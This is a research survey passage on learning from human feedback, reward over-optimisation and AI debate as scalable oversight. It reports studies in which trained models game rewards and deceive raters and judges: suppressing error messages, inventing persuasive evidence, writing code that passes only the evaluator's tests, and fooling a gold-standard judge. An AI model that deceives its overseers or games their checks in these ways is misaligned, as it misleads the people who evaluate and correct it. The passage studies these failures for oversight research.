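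Someone has to supply that model, and the comparisons alone may not show whether it is right. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses the Bradley-Terry formula without assuming any knowledge of how its simulated raters err, and warns that this can lead to poor inferences about what they prefer. Correcting for inattention is a modest change, but correcting for the passport would require knowing what the raters believed about it. A system that overrode their answers because it guessed those beliefs wrongly could do more harm than one that accepted the answers as given.

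### When raters see only part of what happened

In the passport example, raters judge a plan without seeing everything that bears on it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, a rater sees only some of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever behaviour seems better on average under that belief. Standard reward modelling ignores this belief and treats the rater's choices as if the rater had seen everything.

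In one example from Lang and colleagues, an AI system installs software on a user's computer and the rater reads only the log. The system can add a command that suppresses error messages, so when a package is missing from the log, the rater can't tell whether the system skipped it or tried to install it and hid the failure. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, suppressing the errors earns the most reward. They call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy looks better than an ideal one because people overestimate it more.

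Suspicious raters cause a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the system turns on long, detailed messages, which the user would rather not read. If raters assume that no message means the system did nothing, the system learns to turn them on. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting proving they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

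Lang and colleagues prove that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only two ways to go wrong in their model, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater. A policy that raters judge best but that is not actually best must show at least one of these failures when compared with a policy that is actually best but that raters do not judge best. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so more data would not help. It also assumes that raters choose sensibly given their beliefs, which Lang and colleagues regard as optimistic.

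An obvious remedy is to include the raters' beliefs in the model. Suppose that raters think there is a 10% chance of the passport arriving late. Let a be how much better Bali is than Alaska if the passport arrives in time, and b how much better it is if the passport is late. The observed gap of 1.39 then means that

0.9a + 0.1b = 1.39

One solution, a = 2.5 and b = −8.6, makes a late passport a disaster, while another, a = 1 and b = 4.9, makes it an improvement. Even a learner that knows exactly what the raters believe can't choose between them, because the comparisons reveal only the average.

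Lang and colleagues work out in general how much of this ambiguity remains. It disappears in their long log example but not in their suppressed errors example. They also tested the remedy with simulated raters in four small cases where standard reward modelling had failed. Accounting for the raters' beliefs produced the best policy in three cases, although they attribute one of these successes to luck because the data did not determine the answer. In another example, some of the reward functions that fit the raters' answers lead to worse behaviour than ignoring beliefs does.

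When no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. But people don't hold beliefs about every detail of a complicated task, and their beliefs differ. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them. Lang and Forré (2025) returned to the subject in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Showing raters more is sometimes simpler. In the travel example, a few comparisons that state whether the passport will arrive would settle a and b directly.

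### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

More information helps only if raters can use it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people everything they needed to check an answer and limited only their time. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models on two tasks. In one, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. People then judged outputs from each model before and after training. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes for each and could run the code. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

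For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments on this task and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests, because they had noticed that people check programs in much the same way. In every case, people approved of more outputs after the training, but the share of correct outputs barely changed.

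| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. The readers used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so neither group was trying less hard.

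Before training, the arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test, even though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

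As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on whether the output was correct. Accuracy improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. Nobody had tried to train a deceptive model, and the reward models came from ordinary sources. The task-specific one even used judgments from people who had no time limit.

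The experiment used models with about 7 billion parameters, which were small even in 2024, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors. Even so, training moved the policy towards outputs on which people's judgment J is a poor guide to correctness, and a reward model's prediction score would not reveal this shift.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model's prediction errors cause further damage when a policy is heavily optimised against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this damage grows in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

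They measured optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The standard measure is the KL divergence, which is 0 if the policy still gives every output its original probability and grows as the probabilities change. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R followed one of two formulas:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

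In best-of-n sampling, the system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold reward changes by ad − bd² under best-of-n sampling and by ad − bd log d under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The constants a and b depend on the method and on the reward model. In both formulas, the first term is the benefit of optimising, and the second is the harm from exploiting the proxy's errors. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. For reinforcement learning, it peaks when log d = a/b − 1. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so it can't be used to detect the decline in gold reward.

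Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, the reward models learned almost nothing. Penalising the policy for moving too far from its starting point had the same effect as stopping training early. A larger policy did not over-optimise more than a smaller one.

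Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. If the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold reward rises about half as much as the proxy score, so optimizing the proxy would never make the gold reward fall. Since it did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the proxy must have had other kinds of error, such as errors that grow on outputs unlike the training data.

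Some newer methods fit the policy directly to people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they have the same overoptimization problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also describes these methods when the gold reward is replaced with the win rate as judged by GPT-4.

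More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far developers can safely push a reward model trained on M comparisons. In a simplified model where the quality of outputs follows a normal distribution, they prove that the possible gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where K is the permitted KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Allowing K to grow much beyond log M brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. Once comparisons are the limit, doubling the gain means multiplying log M by four, so a developer who started with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion.

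Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. The formula fitted the peak reward closely, even when noise changed a third of the answers. It fitted far better than growth proportional to M or its square root, but with the smallest reward model the results could not distinguish it from growth proportional to log M. They chose among existing outputs instead of training a policy, and they left tests with human preferences to future work.

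Studies of this kind share a weakness, because they count any increase in the gold-standard score as an improvement. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score straight away, and others wrote out their reasoning first. Policies trained with the judges that scored straight away over-optimised in the familiar way, while policies trained with the reasoning judges achieved very high gold-standard scores.

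When Liu, Yu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that these policies had also learned to deceive the gold standard, so a plot of gold reward against optimisation would have looked like a success. The policies also deceived GPT-4.1, the judge for a popular benchmark. One with 8 billion parameters won around 90% of creative-writing comparisons against a baseline model and ranked above several much stronger systems. If the gold standard is treated as J, better imitation had narrowed the gap between J and Ĵ, and the policy then exploited the gap between V and J. Wen and colleagues had found an equivalent result with human judges.

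### Training assistants for the rater

If raters can't judge an output well enough, developers can train AI systems to help them. Leike and colleagues call their version recursive reward modelling. Developers first use ordinary reward modelling to train assistants on tasks that people can judge unaided. The assistants then help people judge a harder task, so developers can train a more capable system, which can help with an even harder task.

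Their main example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every comparison would take too long, so one assistant summarises the plot, another checks the grammar, and others report on the characters and the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the book, and people can check the results. For the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment, an assistant could write harder tests than the students managed in ten minutes.

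The scheme depends on outputs being easier to judge than to produce at every level. Leike and colleagues admit that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, but argue that asking for an explanation makes judging easier again. Wen and colleagues' reading task gives some reason to doubt this, because their models had to explain their answers, and after training the explanations made errors harder to spot. An assistant that looked up every quotation in the passage might have caught the invented evidence, but probably not the selective use of real quotations.

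Leike and colleagues also leave open whether small mistakes by the assistants lead to larger ones in the systems they help train. People might forget to check some aspect of a task, and the new system could then handle that aspect in any way as long as the rest scored well. One suggestion is to have one assistant list things to check and another point out what is missing. Debate, the other main proposal for helping the rater, relies on such criticism throughout.

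### Preferences as the wrong target

All of this assumes that people's preferences are worth learning if they are accurate and well informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) rejects preferences as the target. One reason is that a preference leaves out why the person holds it. A traveller may choose Alaska over Bali because it is cheaper, or because they promised to visit an aunt there. The comparison records the same choice either way, but if the aunt moves to Bali, only the traveller who made the promise has a reason to switch.

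Using a single score also assumes that any two options can be ranked or are equally good. But someone torn between keeping a promise and taking a long-awaited holiday may neither prefer one nor consider them equally good. Christiano and colleagues let their raters say that two clips could not be compared, then left those answers out of the data. This probably loses little for robot movements, but with conflicting obligations it would remove the evidence that no ranking exists.

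People can also have preferences that an AI system ought not to serve, such as a wish to deceive someone. A good travel agent is expected to remind customers that they need a passport, be honest about prices and refuse to forge a visa, as well as offer trips they like. On this view, alignment should aim at standards that suit the system's role, and both the user and the other people affected must agree to those standards.

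A partial reply is that comparisons don't have to express personal preferences. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors what each task was and, for one robot, asked them to favour clips in which it stood upright. The contractors were judging how well the robot met an instruction, regardless of their own tastes. Lang and colleagues likewise note that a written constitution or specification can guide raters' choices. A company could ask raters which plan better meets the standards of an honest travel agent and fit the Bradley-Terry formula to their answers as before.

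Leike and colleagues go further and claim that reward modelling is neutral between ethical theories, as long as people can give enough feedback. They deliberately set aside whose preferences should count and how to combine them. A critic who thinks alignment is mainly about agreeing on standards would say this leaves out the central question. Reward modelling also isn't entirely neutral, because a single score can't represent values that can't be ranked against each other.

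The objection is strongest against treating a reward model's score as a full account of what is good for people. It is weaker when a developer uses comparisons to teach a particular skill or apply standards people have already agreed on. Even then, a rater who doesn't know about the passport can't tell that an apparently honest plan has left it out.

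## The 2018 debate game and the place of the judge in it

In a debate, a second AI system can earn reward by telling the rater about the passport. Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version as a game with five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
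5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

The judge follows a written instruction, which can be as short as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debaters can be two copies of one network that improves by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did at Go. Neither has to defend a falsehood, because each picks its own answer in step 2. The zero-sum scoring in step 5 rewards each debater for exposing the other's false claims. If both could earn reward by seeming honest, they could settle on lies that sounded consistent, and neither would gain by exposing them.

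Developers need the debate only during training. Afterwards they can stop at step 2, so someone who asks the finished system where to go on holiday gets an answer without a debate. Hubinger (2020) argues in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that training favours the position most likely to win, because the first debater may defend any position. If honest and helpful positions win most often, the opening answer will be honest and helpful. Hubinger considers it an open question whether they do, since a position with many parts may be hard to defend even if it is true.

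The proposal therefore depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting. One reason to expect it to hold is that a lie has to fit the facts around it. In an informal version with human debaters, both players could see a photograph of a cat but the judge could not. An honest player might point to a small rectangle and say its centre was the cat's green eye. A liar who said the green was a blade of grass would then have to explain why there was no green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Honest players tended to win, but this was never a formal experiment.

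Irving and colleagues hope that, if the claim is true, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Training also has to reach that strategy and keep it. They worry about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer see any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

### The vacation debate

In the vacation example, the first debater, Alice, proposes Alaska and the second, Bob, proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks.

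Suppose the same judge could hear this debate many times, with no memory of the earlier occasions, and we stopped the debate at different points to ask for a verdict. The rates below are invented. The last column gives the score gap that a reward model would learn from them.

| What the judge has heard | Verdicts for Bali | Score gap in favour of Bali |
|---|---|---|
| The two answers | 80% | +1.39 |
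| The passport objection | 10% | −2.20 |
| The reply about expedited service | 80% | +1.39 |

In all three rows, the judge prefers Bali if they can get there and prefers Alaska to a cancelled trip. Only their belief about the passport changes, so V stays fixed while J(Bali, c) falls and then recovers as the context c grows. The first and third rows have the same number, but the first verdict was right only by luck, because the judge had not thought about passports.

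Irving and colleagues want the debate to end when the losing debater resigns because they no longer expect any further statement to change the judge's mind. It should not end just because the judge feels sure, since this judge might have felt sure of Bali after the opening answers and sure of Alaska one statement later. To check this, they suggest asking for the judge's opinion at several points. If the opinion still changes with every statement near the end, the method isn't working.

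The debaters follow a single line of argument, in which each statement answers the one before, rather than listing every consideration, such as Bali's nicer beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. If Alice had responded to Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she should have lost, because she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best answer. This rule makes sense for trained debaters, which are supposed to open with the best answer they have, though it would be harsh on a person thinking aloud. If the judge can correctly rank any two destinations, two statements are enough, because Bob can name a better place and win whenever Alice opens with anything but the best one.

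Irving and colleagues compare judging a debate to watching professionals play Go. The right first move depends on a vast tree of possible games, but a single game between strong players is evidence about which moves were good, even for an amateur who couldn't assess them directly. The comparison only works if both debaters are strong, because a single line of argument between weak debaters shows very little about the lines they missed.

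### The complexity ladder

To see how much debate could add in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program H that reads a statement and answers yes or no. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Computer scientists commonly use polynomial time as a formal version of "feasible". The AI systems, by contrast, have unlimited computing power.

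| Statements before the verdict | The system gets a "yes" if | Training method | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | Supervised learning | P |
| One | there is an x with H(q, x) | Reinforcement learning | NP |
| Two | there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) | Two-round debate | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | "there is" and "for every" alternate to the end | Debate of variable length | PSPACE |

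If there are no statements, the judge H answers the question q alone and the system learns to copy H's answer. With one statement, the system offers a solution x and H only has to check it, as a person can check a completed sudoku that they could not have solved. A rater in ordinary reward learning does the same. In a debate with two statements, Alice offers x and Bob looks for a reply y that makes H reject it. Alice wins only if H would accept x after every possible reply.

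Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. This means that for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play solves it. The proof of this theorem is two lines long, because it is a textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating formula of this kind, and the judge, H, is the program at the end of the formula.

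Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose Alice says there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The true numbers are 97 and 75, so to reach 173 she has to misstate at least one of them. Bob points to a false count, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue. After ten halvings they are arguing about one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does only some addition and one test, while counting directly would take about a thousand tests. For numbers up to 2ⁿ, n halvings replace 2ⁿ tests. Alice's best opening claim is 172, because Bob then has no winning reply.

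The theorem allows the judge, H, to be chosen to suit the problem. To count primes, H must be able to test for primality, and to settle a game of Go, H must know the rules and count the score. In practice the judge is a person, whom nobody designed for the problem. The theorem doesn't establish which problems debate would solve with that person as judge, so it can't show that a human judge is adequate. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and note that the judges in them are limited but free of error. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) refines the theory within the same kind of model, proving that for a closely related class of problems, the number of queries the judge needs grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

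Even rare errors by H can matter a great deal. Suppose H wrongly accepts one x in a million. Someone who tested H on random inputs would probably conclude that it was reliable. But "there is an x with H(q, x)" is true if even one such x exists, and a perfect player will find it. A further round of debate corrects the error only if Bob has a reply that leads H to decide correctly.

Irving and colleagues conclude that above some threshold of judging ability, only the strength of the debaters limits what debate can do. Whether people are above that threshold is an empirical question. In one of their examples, the debate is about a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the debate narrows to a single inference. The debaters agree that operation F is the left adjoint of operation G, that G is unique,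 and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that F is unique. A judge who doesn't know what an adjoint is can still see that she is wrong. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, because it is unclear how often people can check reasoning about concepts they don't understand.

### Where reward learning comes in

People have too little time to judge every debate, so most of the reward would come from the predictor Ĵ(x, c), which developers train on the verdicts people do give. Debate in this form is a kind of reward learning, with an opponent that may help protect the learned model. In ordinary reward learning, a policy that finds an output the reward model overrates gets the reward. In a debate, exploiting such an error makes the opponent lose, so the opponent has a reason to look for a reply that corrects the predictor, but it has just as much reason to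 look for errors that favour its own side.

Irving and colleagues argue that the predictor can be less capable than the debaters, since they assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. It should then also need less training data. The assumption seems reasonable for the passport debate, where finding out about expedited service may take research but understanding that two weeks is soon enough takes very little.

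But even when the judging task is easy, a weaker predictor has to reproduce what people decide, including decisions that depend on their general knowledge. A person who hears about the two-week service may wonder when the trip starts, what the service costs and whether the claim sounds too convenient. A small model trained on people's verdicts could learn instead that the side with the last specific number usually wins. That shortcut might predict the verdicts in early debates well, then fail once the debaters learned to invent numbers.

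Developers would have to keep checking the predictor against people throughout training, because the debaters change its inputs. Hubinger warns that training a model to predict human judgments, though it saves data, could raise safety concerns of its own.

Recent experiments give the assumption mixed support. Carro and colleagues gave eight AI models, all weaker than the debaters on standard benchmarks, the same kind of debate that had helped their human judges. When the models were not told to hold a particular belief beforehand, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing. This shows that a weaker judge can get worse after reading a debate of a kind that helps people. It is not a direct test of the 2018 proposal, because the models were deciding which statement was true and had not been trained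 to predict human verdicts.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether a weaker judge gives a more accurate signal after a debate than after consultancy or seeing only the answer. According to Kenton and colleagues, it found that debate without training the debaters helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate can therefore be useful even with a weak judge, provided the debaters can recognise the errors the judge would miss.

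The training experiment by Kenton and colleagues supports the assumption more directly, since a frozen judge's verdicts remained informative even though the judge was weaker than the trained debaters. But judging was easy enough only when the critic's statements were limited to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length.

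A verdict may also contain too little information to train a good predictor. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that their reasoning judges were effective only when trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning as well as its scores. If the same is true of human judges, developers would need them to explain their verdicts, which would take some of the time that the predictor is meant to save.

### The MNIST experiment

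Language models in 2018 could not hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each image. The debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge. The honest debater argued for the true digit, and the dishonest one argued for a false digit. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest debater could choose misleading ones.

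Irving and colleagues trained the judge to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels, then froze it before any debates took place. If they had trained it alongside the debaters, it could have learned from the correct labels how liars usually play. That would have spoiled the test, because debate is meant for questions where nobody has the labels. The judge therefore had to rely on what it had already learned about digits.

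A search program, rather than a trained network, chose each debater's pixels. For each choice, it tried 10,000 continuations and checked how the judge would respond at the end. The experiment therefore approximates very strong play by debaters with full access to a fixed judge.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar can change its claim | Honest wins, liar must declare a digit first |
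|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column gives the usual headline result, but it is not fully comparable with the judge's unaided accuracy. On random pixels, the judge had to pick one digit out of ten. When the liar had to declare a digit, the judge only compared the two digits that the debaters claimed, though the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies about an image for it to count as a win. In the middle column, the judge still chose among ten digits, and any wrong answer counted as a win for the liar. The gains there were smaller, at 11.5 and 15 percentage points.

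Declaring a digit in advance made such a difference because the lying debater could no longer change its claim to fit the pixels already revealed. Alice's claim about the first mistake in the long proof constrains her in the same way, since she can't switch to a new objection each time Bob answers one.

The liar won the remaining 11.1% of the six-pixel games. These successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, whereas the judge's errors on random pixels had no obvious pattern. A 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink. To prove that a 5 is not an 8, the honest debater would want to show the blank gap where an 8 has a stroke, which the rules did not allow.

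This is a small example of what could happen to a learned predictor of human verdicts. Training on ordinary examples had left the judge with systematic weaknesses that its average accuracy did not reveal, and a strong search found them. The central claim also depends on the rules of the game, since a lie about an 8 was hard to refute because the rules excluded the best evidence against it.

### What the central claim requires of a judge

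In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied a generalised version of the digit game. In their "feature debates", the world is a long list of facts, or features, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Two debaters, who both know every feature, propose answers and then take turns revealing N features each. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

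The model assumes a lot about the judge. Before the debate, they know how likely each possible world is. They draw the correct conclusion from every feature they see, except that they ignore the fact that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. They can check any one feature, so lying about a feature is pointless if the opponent points out the lie. Their only limit is that they can take in at most 2N features.

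If the answer depends on no more than N features, the debate reaches the true answer, since either debater can reveal all of them. With one more relevant feature, even a judge who reasons this well can run out of patience before seeing them all, and in an unlucky world the result can be as wrong as possible.

One way to exhaust that patience is to repeat exchanges like the one about the passport. Kovařík and Carey construct questions where the right answer has an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge drops the right answer, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. Suppose Bali is the better choice, but Alice can keep raising such objections about visas, strikes and vaccinations. If Bob can answer each one in a single statement, the verdict depends on who speaks last, but if he needs three, he falls behind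 regardless of the order.

On other questions, the judge keeps changing their mind until the end. An extreme example is the question of whether the number of true features is odd, because each new true feature reverses the answer. If true features are rare, the judge is confident after every statement that no more will appear, but the next statement reveals another.

Both problems suggest testing a debate by running it again with the speaking order reversed. Suppose the judge ends up 10% confident in Bali when Alice speaks last and 80% confident when Bob does. In a feature debate, every answer between the two is an equally good opening for the debaters. The true answer can't be close to both ends of the range, so the result can be wrong by at least 35 percentage points. Kovařík and Carey conclude that a debate probably tracks the truth poorly if its outcome depends heavily on the speaking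 order.

Moving second helped the honest debater in the digit game. With six pixels and no declared answer, the honest debater won 81.5% of games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. Making the liar declare a digit, the rule that helped the honest debater most, reduced this gap from 14.1 percentage points to 3. With four pixels, the same rule reduced the gap from 17.4 points to 2.9.

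A debate can pass this test and still give the wrong answer. Suppose a trip is possible only if ten conditions are all met, each has a 50% chance, and each debater can reveal five. All ten are in fact met. The honest debater shows five of them, and the opponent talks about something else. The judge now thinks the trip has a 1 in 32 chance of being possible, about 3%, and reversing the order does not change this estimate.

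A shrewder judge would consider what the opponent had not revealed. The opponent could have won by showing that any condition had failed, so its silence suggests that all ten were met. Irving and colleagues rely on this inference in the cat game, where a player who could disprove a claim with one pixel, but doesn't, in effect admits that the claim is true. The judge in a feature debate never reasons this way. A human judge could, but would need to understand the debaters' incentives and trust that the opponent was competent.

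Debate works better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Each argument then moves the judge's belief by a fixed amount on the same scale as the score gaps above, both debaters use their strongest arguments first, and the order makes no difference. Short debates can still favour the wrong side. Suppose Bali has two advantages worth 0.9 each and ten drawbacks worth 0.3 each, and the judge starts out undecided. All the evidence together totals 1.8 − 3.0 = −1.2, which gives a 23% chance that Bali is better. If each debater has only two turns, the total is 1.8 − 0.6 = +1.2, and the judge gives Bali a 77% chance.

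These results understate the power of debate in one respect, because the model's debaters can only reveal single facts. In the prime-counting example, Alice's totals are general claims that she is committed to and Bob can attack, which is why ten exchanges could settle a question about 1,024 numbers. Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to the success of debate and leave them for future models.

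In another respect the results are too optimistic, because real judges don't start with the right beliefs. Irving and colleagues worry about a debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts. The opponent's reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects, and a debate that follows a single line of argument may never reach a defence of those premises. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues note that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one. People running debates could take a majority vote of several judges, give more weight to people who judge well, or exclude the kinds of question that people judge badly. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one with the wrong starting probabilities, and warn that failures that otherwise occur only in unlucky worlds might then become normal.

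## Verdicts as estimates of considered judgment

Kovařík and Carey assume that every question has a right answer, and ask whether a debate would reach it. When the question is what someone wants, it is less clear what makes an answer right. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell present debate as a way of learning values. They treat the right answer as the judge's considered judgment, and a verdict as an estimate of it.

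### Why direct answers fall short

The simplest way to learn values is to ask people which actions or outcomes are better, as reward learning does. If people answered reliably, only the machine learning could go wrong. Irving and Askell give four reasons why people don't:

- **Biases.** People favour their own group, for example, and direct answers mostly reflect quick, intuitive thinking with little slow deliberation.
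- **Missing knowledge.** Whether an injury amounts to malpractice may depend on details of both medicine and law. Some questions need more kinds of expertise than any one person has.
- **Limited capacity for thought.** Nobody can work out the best transit system for a city in their head, even with all the facts in front of them.
- **Local standards.** In a trust game, one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. In some communities the correct amount may be at least half. Asking earlier players how much the second player *should* return could reveal this standard, but asking how much most players *do* return would not.

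In all four cases, Irving and Askell believe that a right answer exists even if the person can't give it. They define it as the answer the person would give if they had all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think, and someone to point out their biases in a way that helped them avoid those biases. Alignment could then mean acting on that answer. If c\* stands for this ideal context, the target is J(x, c\*), whereas an ordinary rater supplies J(x, c) with little in c beyond the question and the options.

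The definition fits the fourth reason less well than the others. A person with all the knowledge in the world would know what each community expects but would still have to decide whether to follow a given community's standard, and people from different places might decide differently. Irving and Askell mostly set this problem aside and discuss the values of one individual, which they consider hard enough.

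### Asking in light of an argument

Nobody can provide c\*, but developers can add to c. Irving and Askell compare the question "Do you prefer A or B?" with "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" They expect answers to the second to be more accurate, because that question covers the reasoning behind the preference.

In a 2018 EA Global talk, Askell gave the example of someone choosing a bicycle. One AI system recommends a red road bike and the other a blue bike with a single fixed gear. The first system points out that the red bike is easier to ride on the local hills. If hills matter enough to the buyer, the second system should concede, because nothing true it could say would change the buyer's mind, not even that the blue bike is $100 cheaper.

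A plain comparison would have recorded only that the buyer prefers one bike to another. Their answer in light of the argument also indicates the reason, which is that being able to ride the hills is worth more than $100 to them. Knowing this helps predict how they would choose between bikes they have never seen. Similarly, a system that has learned roughly how much people like to eat at one meal doesn't have to ask whether they would prefer an omelette or 1,000 hot dogs. Askell accepts that plain questions could teach a system the same things, but thinks that finding people's reasons could be quicker. Speed matters because she and Irving can't rule out needing tens of millions of short interactions with people.

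Reasons also partly address Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' complaint that a preference leaves out why the person holds it. But an argument can change a person's answer without being a reason they would stand by. The traveller learns something new from the passport objection, and recalls something they already knew when reminded how much they hated the cold last winter. A remark that Alaska is where dull people go might change their answer just as effectively. The data would show that each of these changed the answer, but not how.

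Even a true and relevant argument can make the data worse. In the vacation debate, a developer who asked for preferences in light of the passport objection but not the reply about expedited service would have ended up further from the traveller's considered judgment than one who presented no arguments. The value of the second question therefore depends on who chooses S, and in a debate two opponents with opposite interests choose it.

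In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving treats "Let a person think for a very long time" as a kind of definition of the right answer, but one that nobody can carry out. He wants a definition that developers can also run as a training algorithm. His candidate is debate, in which one exchange between strong debaters stands in for all the arguments a person might consider in a lifetime of reflection. He also expects that anyone with a better way of deciding something could explain their reasons to him, so he would not have to take the decision on faith. If some good decisions can't be explained, debate will miss them.

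### Facts and values in the same label

To use Irving and Askell's examples, people who train a system to make statements might label "rain falls from clouds", "rain is good for plants" and "many people dislike rain" as good things for it to say. All three get the same label, "better", although the first is about the weather, the second is about what benefits a plant, and the third is a fact about what people value.

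Sorting the labels afterwards would be difficult, because people apply their values through concepts that require factual knowledge. Askell illustrates this with the rule "do not harm someone needlessly". Pushing someone over while shaking their hand breaks the rule, but pushing them out of the way of a car does not. People see the difference immediately, yet they would struggle to write a test that covers every case. A system has to use the same examples to learn both what counts as harm and when harm is justified.

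Irving and Askell suggest adding text from books and the internet to the human answers. Ideally, the text would supply only information about the world, and the human answers would show which patterns in it are good. That separation is hard to achieve because books are full of praise and blame, and a model that learns to predict the text will learn those evaluations too.

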